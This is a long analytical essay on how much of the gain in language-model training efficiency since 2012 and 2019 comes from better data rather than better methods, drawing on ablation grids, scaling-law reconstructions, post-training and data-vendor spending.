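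These measured gains come from curves fitted to models of several sizes. Individual training runs give gains of 2.7 for the four components and 5.9 for the whole change. Either way, the gains are sub-multiplicative (they combine to less than their product), but the size of the shortfall for the four components is uncertain. All the models were trained on the same corpus, so the experiment shows overlap among methods but doesn't test for overlap between methods and data.

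Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. An engine from a Ford Model T might work worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so testing engines this way would overestimate the modern engine's contribution. In their own totals, they shrink the individual gains to match the measured combined gain while keeping them in proportion on a logarithmic scale, the rule in the last row of the table of splits above.

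Removing a part from a finished recipe measures what that part adds when the others are already in place. Suppose a recipe with two new parts is twice as efficient as the old one, and removing either part reduces efficiency by a factor of 1.5. Each part alone then improves the old recipe by a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.33. Two such gains multiply to only 1.78, so the parts are worth more together than separately. Multiplying the two losses instead gives 2.25, which is more than 2 and could wrongly suggest that the gains overlap.

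Patel and Han's figures have the same ambiguity. The hypothetical example and the two orders above assume that they measured the corpus gain with the 2019 recipe and the recipe gain on the 2019 corpus, but their description of the method doesn't specify this. If they instead used the 2025 recipe and the 2025 corpus for these measurements, a new corpus alone would give a gain of 4.1 and a new recipe alone a gain of 1.25. These multiply to about 5, which is less than the combined gain of 15, so data and methods would reinforce each other.

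The Shapley split would still be 7.0 and 2.15, because it averages the same four numbers. But a developer who already has a new corpus benefits less from a new recipe if the gains overlap, and more if they reinforce each other. The roughly additive scores fit overlap better, but publishing the compute multipliers for all four combinations of old and new corpus and recipe would settle the question.

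### When neither works alone

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose solutions a program can check, requires both a collection of tasks and a learning procedure that can use them. Either one is of little use to a developer without the other.

Suppose that neither the tasks nor the procedure saves any compute alone, but together they save a factor of 10. The Shapley value gives each a factor of √10, about 3.2, which is half the credit on a logarithmic scale. The split is equal because the example is symmetric, and it doesn't reflect which part was harder to invent or cost more. If the analyst instead credits each part with the gain that developers would lose without it, each gets credit for the whole gain, and the shares add up to 200%.

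A percentage is more informative when it measures the effect of changing the amount or quality of one part while the other stays fixed. If doubling the number of tasks raised the saving from 10-fold to 12-fold, the extra factor of 1.2 would be a data gain for a developer who already had the procedure. Replacing the procedure while keeping the same tasks would measure a methods gain. Forecasters need figures like these because they want to know how much the next improvement in either part will add.

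When a method produces its own data, analysts can't hold the data fixed while changing the method. AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, learned Go from games it played against itself, and a different learning procedure would have led to different games. Some people would therefore count the whole gain as algorithmic. That convention is reasonable for self-play, but it fits less well when people write the training tasks, because developers can give the same tasks to two different procedures.

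Filters for web text raise a milder version of the problem, because better methods can produce better classifiers and so better corpora. But developers can use the finished corpus to train any model, so a grid experiment will attribute the whole gain to data, including the part that better classifiers made possible. This correctly measures the effect of changing the corpus, but it doesn't estimate what would have happened without research on methods.

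Data and method depend on each other more closely when the filter adapts to the model during training. Yu, Das and Xiong developed MATES to do this because the most useful text changes as a model learns. MATES measures how much particular examples help the model during training, and trains a small second model to predict this for other text. The second model then selects the data for the next part of training. A different recipe could lead to a different selection, so an experimenter can't simply move "the MATES corpus" from one recipe to another. Freezing the selected text would allow a fair comparison but remove the adaptation.

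### The reference model and the compute level

The measured rate of progress also depends on which old recipe an analyst chooses as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before but with no new techniques. Their compute multiplier relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their multiplier relative to an ordinary transformer stays at 2. The first multiplier grows because the gap between transformers and LSTMs widens as compute increases.

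A small old corpus can have the same effect on the data side. If OpenWebText is the reference, the multiplier for a large modern corpus would grow with compute even if nobody improved the text further, because larger runs have to repeat OpenWebText more often.

Measuring with only one size of training set can also hide what a method contributes at other sizes. Yona and colleagues show this with a classifier that gives each point the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the training data. Versions using one, three and five neighbours were equally accurate with 300 training points, but the one-neighbour version did better with fewer points. Their extension of the Shapley value averages an algorithm's lead over a baseline across training sets of every size, so it gives the one-neighbour version the most credit.

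The gain from data can also change with scale. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compares models that take both images and text, trained with the same recipe on either curated or uncurated data. At equal answer length, curation raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points for models with 1 billion parameters, 15.6 for 2 billion and 21.2 for 4 billion. These gains are measured in accuracy points, not compute multipliers, and three sizes are too few to establish a trend. But they are a counterexample to the idea that curation always matters less for larger models.

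*Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) offers a reason such results differ. It distinguishes curation that improves the best result a model can reach from curation that only lets the model reach the same result with less data. The first kind is possible only if the original training data is a poor match for the target task and curation corrects the mismatch. With the second kind, a model trained on curated data should lose its lead over one trained on uncurated data as both approach the same limit. The share of progress credited to data would then depend on how long the models trained.

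Data's share of the total gain can change even if its multiplier doesn't. Gundlach and colleagues list small-scale gains in compute efficiency of 7.9x for the methods they tested, about 2x for mixture of experts, 1.6x for tokenizers and 3x for data. These multiply to about 76x, and data accounts for 25% of the total on a log scale. At 2023 compute budgets, their extrapolated gain from methods, including mixture of experts, is 3,360x. If the tokenizer and data factors stay the same, the total is about 16,000x and data's share falls to 11%.

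Both shares are far below the 72% from Patel and Han's experiment, for two reasons. Their corpora improved by a factor of 12.0 instead of 3, and their oldest recipe, GPT-2's, already used a transformer. Their comparison therefore excludes the switch from LSTMs, which accounts for most of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.

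## How much of progress at the frontier comes from data?

No leading developer has published an experiment that separates data from methods in its largest models. Small experiments, the historical record and the judgement of people who follow the field suggest that data supplied roughly half or more of the efficiency gained in pretraining since 2019. Data's share of the gain since 2012 is probably much smaller, because that period includes the switch to the transformer. Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from post-training, where data and methods are hardest to tell apart.

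Efficiency is also only part of the improvement at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides gains in benchmark scores among bigger training runs, progress shared by all developers, the advantages of particular firms, and the peculiarities of individual models. The top score rose by 54 percentage points between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. In log-odds, the unit of the analysis, bigger runs account for more than the whole rise and shared progress for a little over a quarter of it, so the other two components must sum to a negative number. This division can't isolate the contribution of data, because a public corpus would count as shared progress and a private one as a firm's advantage.

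### Why many people credit data

Millidge's main example compares two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) and Meta's Llama 2 (2023). They have nearly the same architecture and training procedure, but Qwen3 performs far better. He thinks a developer with unlimited text like Llama 2's training data would need orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's corpus, which is larger and contains a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

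The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't hold compute fixed, and Qwen3 also benefited from two more years of work on post-training. Its lead is probably largest on the tasks its corpus targets. Millidge accepts this, and guesses that Llama 2 would be better at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, though he doubts that anyone needs a model to do so.

He also argues that the progress analysts attribute to compute depended partly on better training text. Developers usually enlarge a model and improve its corpus at the same time. He thinks a model the size of GPT-4 trained on text like GPT-3's would do much worse than GPT-4, but probably nobody has trained one.

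In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one reader pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher (2021) matched the HellaSwag scores of two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with about a tenth of the compute. None of the three relied on distillation or synthetic text, and the commenter took the gap as evidence of a large gain from methods. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the article, replied that Gopher's corpus contained about 20 times as much text from books. The two later families both trained on The Pile, which also did badly in Patel and Han's experiment. Better tuning at DeepMind could explain part of the gap, but it is hard to see how progress in published methods could give the older model a tenfold advantage.

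Anson Ho reaches a similar view by considering the size of the total gain. In his article for Epoch AI, he guesses that software progress is about 10-fold a year once post-training compute is included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times more efficient. Ho finds it hard to believe that the differences in architecture between the two could produce a gain that large, and concludes that most of it probably comes from better data.

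He is "not yet totally convinced that the numbers add up", because some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. The small experiments don't explain all of the progress either. Ho's rate of 10-fold a year would compound to a million-fold gain over six years, while the joint gain in Patel and Han's grid was about 15-fold over the same length of time. That is a fifth of the million-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, and it leaves a factor of nearly 70,000 unexplained. Post-training, gains that appear only in large models, and benchmark-targeted data could each account for some of that factor. Ho's rate could also be too high.

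### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes, a safety researcher who says he is not an expert on training language models, thinks the term "algorithmic progress" covers several different things, which he sorts into five groups.

| Group | Examples | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm, after the transformer | Mixture of experts, optimizers | Less than 10-fold since 2018 |
| Longer contexts | Attention that needs less memory | Important, but no figure |
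| Tuning for particular hardware | FlashAttention, less precise arithmetic | Perhaps 20-fold over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert examples, synthetic text, distillation, filtering | Important, but no general figure |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't describe well | Learning from human preferences, use of tools | No figure |

The first estimate comes from multiplying rough numbers. Byrnes allows a factor of about 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for a set of smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2 for later or untested ideas, which gives a total factor of about 9.

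He then checks the breakdown against nanochat, which matched GPT-2 for about 1/600 of the original cost. His proposed split is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from tuning for hardware and 8 from better data. If we count only the learning algorithm and data, the two factors that reduce training FLOP, data accounts for 56% of the gain on a log scale. This shows that his explanation is possible, but it isn't a measurement, since he chose the four numbers to fit the total.

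Byrnes disagrees with Ho about what the perplexity-based estimate includes. He believes better data raises benchmark scores but only slightly lowers perplexity on a fixed text, so he doesn't use data to explain the eight-month halving time. His claim about perplexity is too strong as a general rule, because adding Wikipedia and other selected sources lowered WikiText perplexity by about a third in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Training on text that resembles the test can lower perplexity substantially, while training on exam-style questions may lower it very little.

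The commenters found weak points in other parts of the breakdown. One listed more than a dozen techniques from the DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including new ways of balancing mixtures of experts and the Muon optimizer. Gundlach replied that his study covers only 2012 to the first half of 2023, and that he considers several of the later techniques important. The same commenter collected published figures showing that large training runs stayed between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed from 2019 to 2024, so hardware tuning seems mostly to have prevented losses as clusters grew.

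That matters for interpreting a statement by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which Byrnes quotes. In 2025, Amodei guessed that improvements were shifting the curve of performance against cost by about 4-fold a year. He said frontier companies regularly find "compute multipliers", often around 1.2, sometimes around 2 and occasionally around 10. His examples are architectural changes and more efficient use of hardware, and he doesn't say how much comes from data.

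Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. To the company, this looks like a 1.5-fold improvement. An outsider who records only the FLOP used sees a bigger run at the same efficiency, so multiplying Amodei's rate by the growth in compute would count the gain twice. This may explain part of the 4-fold figure, but only Anthropic could confirm it.

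### How much the transformer explains

Gundlach and colleagues offer the main alternative to the data-led account. They attribute most of the progress between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla reallocation, two changes in methods whose benefits grow with compute. They trained all their models on a single corpus, C4, so none of the gain they measured can come from better text.

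Researchers trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and compared how quickly the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell as training compute, C, increased. It fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for modern transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a relatively easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extended to typical 2017 compute budgets, the curves imply that the transformer would need about 77 times less.

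At the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the current version of the study reconstructs the total as follows:

| Change | Compute multiplier | Log-share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla reallocation | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. Ho's article discusses an earlier version of the study, in which the total gain exceeded 20,000-fold at a larger budget of 10^23 FLOP, so its figures can't be combined with those from the later version.

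Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period. Dividing that by 3,360 leaves a factor of 6.5 for better data, better tokenizers, omitted methods and errors in either estimate. If all of that factor came from data, data would account for 19% of the 22,000-fold gain on a log scale.

The remainder is too uncertain to measure data's contribution. The LSTM runs stopped below about 10^17 FLOP, so the reconstruction extends their curve by five orders of magnitude, and over that range a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the total. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, once keeping the curve fixed at the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP and once changing only the exponent.

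| Assumption about the exponents | Reconstructed gain | Factor left over from 22,000 |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 3,360 | 6.5 |
| 25% closer, curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP | 485 | 45 |
| 25% further apart, curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP | 35,860 | 0.6 |
| 25% closer, only the exponent changed | 17 | 1,300 |
| 25% further apart, only the exponent changed | 2.16 million | 0.01 |

The middle two rows are more informative, because changing only the exponent also moves the curve away from the losses that researchers measured. Even in those rows, the factor left for data and everything else ranges from 45 to less than 1. A factor below 1 would mean that methods alone had produced more than the entire gain. The 22,000-fold estimate also has a very wide interval. Researchers spent years learning how to tune and scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that similar effort might have produced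 LSTMs that scale better, in which case the transformer would deserve less of the credit.

Their reconstruction also suggests that growing budgets, rather than a steady supply of new ideas, drove much of the measured progress, since the transformer's lead over LSTMs widens with compute. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that a historical dataset includes models from different years with similar compute, which should help separate the two effects. This is true in principle, but compute and publication date rose so closely together that the effects are hard to separate.

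### Why both accounts can be right

The transformer can explain most of the gain since 2012 but very little of the gain since 2019, because nearly all leading language models were already transformers by then. Later changes to the transformer barely affected its slope in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, where the exponent was 0.089 for the early version and 0.093 for the modern one.

The reconstructed gain from methods is 3,360-fold if the starting point is an LSTM, but only about 9.6-fold if it is a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule. The next table gives a rough calculation that combines each figure with three possible gains from data: the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature, the 6.5 left over from their comparison, and the 12.0 from Patel and Han's grid.

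| Starting recipe | Data's log-share if data gave 3-fold | If 6.5-fold | If 12-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Early transformer | 33% | 45% | 52% |

These shares assume that the gains multiply, and they mix results from different budgets and tests, so no single cell is an estimate of the true share. But moving the starting point from an LSTM to a transformer more than doubles data's share in every column.

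The measure of performance also matters. Gundlach and colleagues compare models' losses on one kind of text, while Patel and Han compare models' answers to questions. A corpus full of explanations and exercises helps more with answering questions than with lowering that loss. The two studies also work at different scales, which affects the comparison in more than one direction. Gundlach and colleagues find that, at about 10^16 FLOP, progress in methods may have been only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold they attribute to Moore's law over ten years.

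The later starting point is usually more relevant for forecasting, because developers can't repeat the gain from switching to the transformer. That would change if they found another architecture with a steeper curve.

### Post-training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions, use tools and reason before answering. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and larger amounts of reinforcement learning. If so, better pretraining text contributed nothing to those gains, and none of the experiments on web corpora measured the main source of OpenAI's progress in that period.

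The new post-training material includes reinforcement-learning environments, model-written solutions that have passed a check, and expert demonstrations, such as a worked solution or a step-by-step record of a task.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes data quantity, quality and coverage. Coverage matters most for post-training. For example, the web contains many finished financial models but few records of how an analyst built one in a spreadsheet, and better filtering can't supply the missing records. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to produce such demonstrations, and the start-up Mechanize turns real software systems into training environments.

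Forethought argues that a shortage of good web text held back progress in 2025 but that reinforcement learning made up for it, which would mean that a method replaced missing data. However, Forethought also thinks that what models learn from reinforcement learning still transfers poorly to other tasks. If so, developers need new environments for each kind of work, and the method creates demand for a different type of data.

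For reasoning models, nobody has measured the contributions of training tasks and learning procedures separately. Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models gave about a 10-fold saving in pretraining compute on math and science benchmarks, but that figure combines the effects of tasks, learning procedures and extra compute. Records of post-training compute are also too sparse to show a trend. If a developer uses ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning and an analyst counts only pretraining compute, the improvement looks like software progress even though part of it comes from the added compute.

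### What developers pay for data

The market for training data has grown very quickly. The data supplier Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to a report by The Information relayed in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, gives yearly rates for Mercor and two competitors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes estimate for Chinese buyers.

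| Company or group | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion a year | Gross revenue, summer 2026 |
| Handshake | Over $1 billion a year | Gross revenue, 2026 |
| Micro1 | $500 million a year | Gross revenue, of which it keeps $150–200 million |
| Six largest Chinese laboratories | About $500 million a year | Spending with US data-labelling firms |

Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data-related costs, including environments. Few separate figures exist for environments. The Forbes estimate doesn't list them separately, and Mercor bought an environment maker, Deeptune, in July 2026, so its future revenue figures will combine the two businesses.

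Individual data records are expensive. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour in an application, so 10,000 records cost 10 million to 30 million yuan. A complete record of someone doing a piece of work can cost about 10,000 yuan.

Byrnes takes spending on this scale as a sign that better data must improve the best models. The spending is reasonable evidence of what the buyers expect, but not of how large the benefit is. The price of a demonstration depends largely on the expert's hourly rate, and Mercor passes on about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. A filtered web corpus such as Ultra-FineWeb is free to download, and so is a published optimizer, so a ranking by cost would put both near the bottom regardless of how much they contribute.

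Laboratories can also misjudge the data they buy. 硅星人 reports that they have begun to calculate the return on their purchases and to run ablations, in which they train with and without a dataset, and that they have blacklisted suppliers whose data was very poor. This suggests that they placed some earlier orders without such checks. Ablations would be far better evidence of the data's value than the amounts spent, but the laboratories keep those results private.

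Spending on data can also rise while data's contribution to progress falls, because each further improvement may cost more once developers have used up the cheap text. Revenue figures are hard to interpret too, since Micro1 sells some datasets to several customers and Mercor's income includes work on evaluating models as well as training them. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), but a valuation reflects expected profits and is an even less direct measure of how much the data improved any model.

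### Do larger models gain less from data?

How much of frontier progress comes from data probably depends on how the data has changed. Strict web filters probably help large models less than small ones. Training on practice material for particular tests may also help large models less, judging by Meta's results from annealing models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

We can't infer much about coverage from either pattern. A larger model can get more out of poor explanations of chemistry, but it can't learn a company's internal procedures from a corpus that doesn't include them. If developers increasingly buy records of work that aren't on the web, the evidence from web filtering is a poor guide to the value of those purchases. Forethought expects data quality to become harder to improve once the training material matches the best human experts. It adds that data in many fields has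 already been approaching that level, so if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

Some methods also require more text. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026) argues that a mixture-of-experts model needs enough tokens for all its parameters, not only those it uses on each token. It also reports, from practitioners' experience, that training on the same text more than about twice hurts these models more than it hurts dense models. If so, the compute saved by using a mixture-of-experts model depends on the supply of fresh text, much as the Chinchilla saving did.

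Small experiments may understate the gains from better methods even more than they misjudge the gains from data. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports 64 training runs with different architectures, all on the same high-quality text, using models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. At this scale, standard benchmarks showed several differences between architectures that were barely visible in runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Those smaller runs take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP each, which is still around 80 times the largest budget in Patel and Han's grid.

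For models of up to 8 billion parameters, the same study recommends combining web text enriched with additional knowledge, as in Nemotron-CC, with Canon layers, a small architectural addition that passes information between neighbouring tokens. It also recommends including examples of reasoning early in pretraining instead of saving them for later stages. But the experiments hold the corpus fixed, so they can't show whether the data or the architecture matters more.

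New methods can also become less effective at larger scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Experiments with small models can therefore miss useful methods and make useless ones look useful, and nobody knows which error is larger.

### Signs that methods matter more again

According to Millidge, developers enlarged their models and improved their data from 2022 to 2024 but changed architectures and training methods little. He saw signs in 2025 that this was changing, including reinforcement learning that finally worked well, new forms of attention at DeepSeek and the spread of the Muon optimizer.

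Muon has the clearest numbers. Chen and colleagues cite two studies in which it gave a 40% gain in compute efficiency over AdamW, the previous standard, across a range of scales. The commenter who criticised Byrnes put the gain at about 2-fold. The lower figure equals a year and a half of progress at the 1.24-fold yearly rate that Patel and Han found for recipes up to 2025, but only four months at the rate of total progress that Ho and colleagues estimate.

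Gundlach and colleagues may have undervalued sparse models. They assign mixture of experts a constant factor of 2, but Chen and colleagues cite scaling laws in which its advantage over ordinary transformers grows with the training budget. If those laws hold, a constant factor taken from smaller models would be too low at the frontier.

Chen and colleagues looked for other changes that make the curve steeper. The most successful was to start with a shallower network and add layers partway through training, so that the model uses less compute while it learns simple patterns. This method matched the loss of a standard transformer with 1.55 times less compute at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times less in a larger run at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. They project that the factor will reach 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP.

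The projection covers four orders of magnitude, so it needs the same caution as the LSTM curve. Even if it is right, a factor of 2.7 equals less than a year of progress at an eight-month halving time. Methods would need to produce several such gains every few years to account for most of the progress in historical estimates.

In the larger run, a model with 7.4 billion parameters matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on CORE, the set of 22 tasks, with about 20 times less compute. Growing the network explains only the factor of 1.8, or a fifth of the gain in logs. The remaining factor of 11 comes from everything else that changed after 2020, including the training text and the rest of the training recipe. GPT-3 13B trained on about 23 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio, so a poor split of compute between parameters and data doesn't explain the gain. Measuring how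 much of the 11-fold gain came from data would require training the new model on text from 2020.
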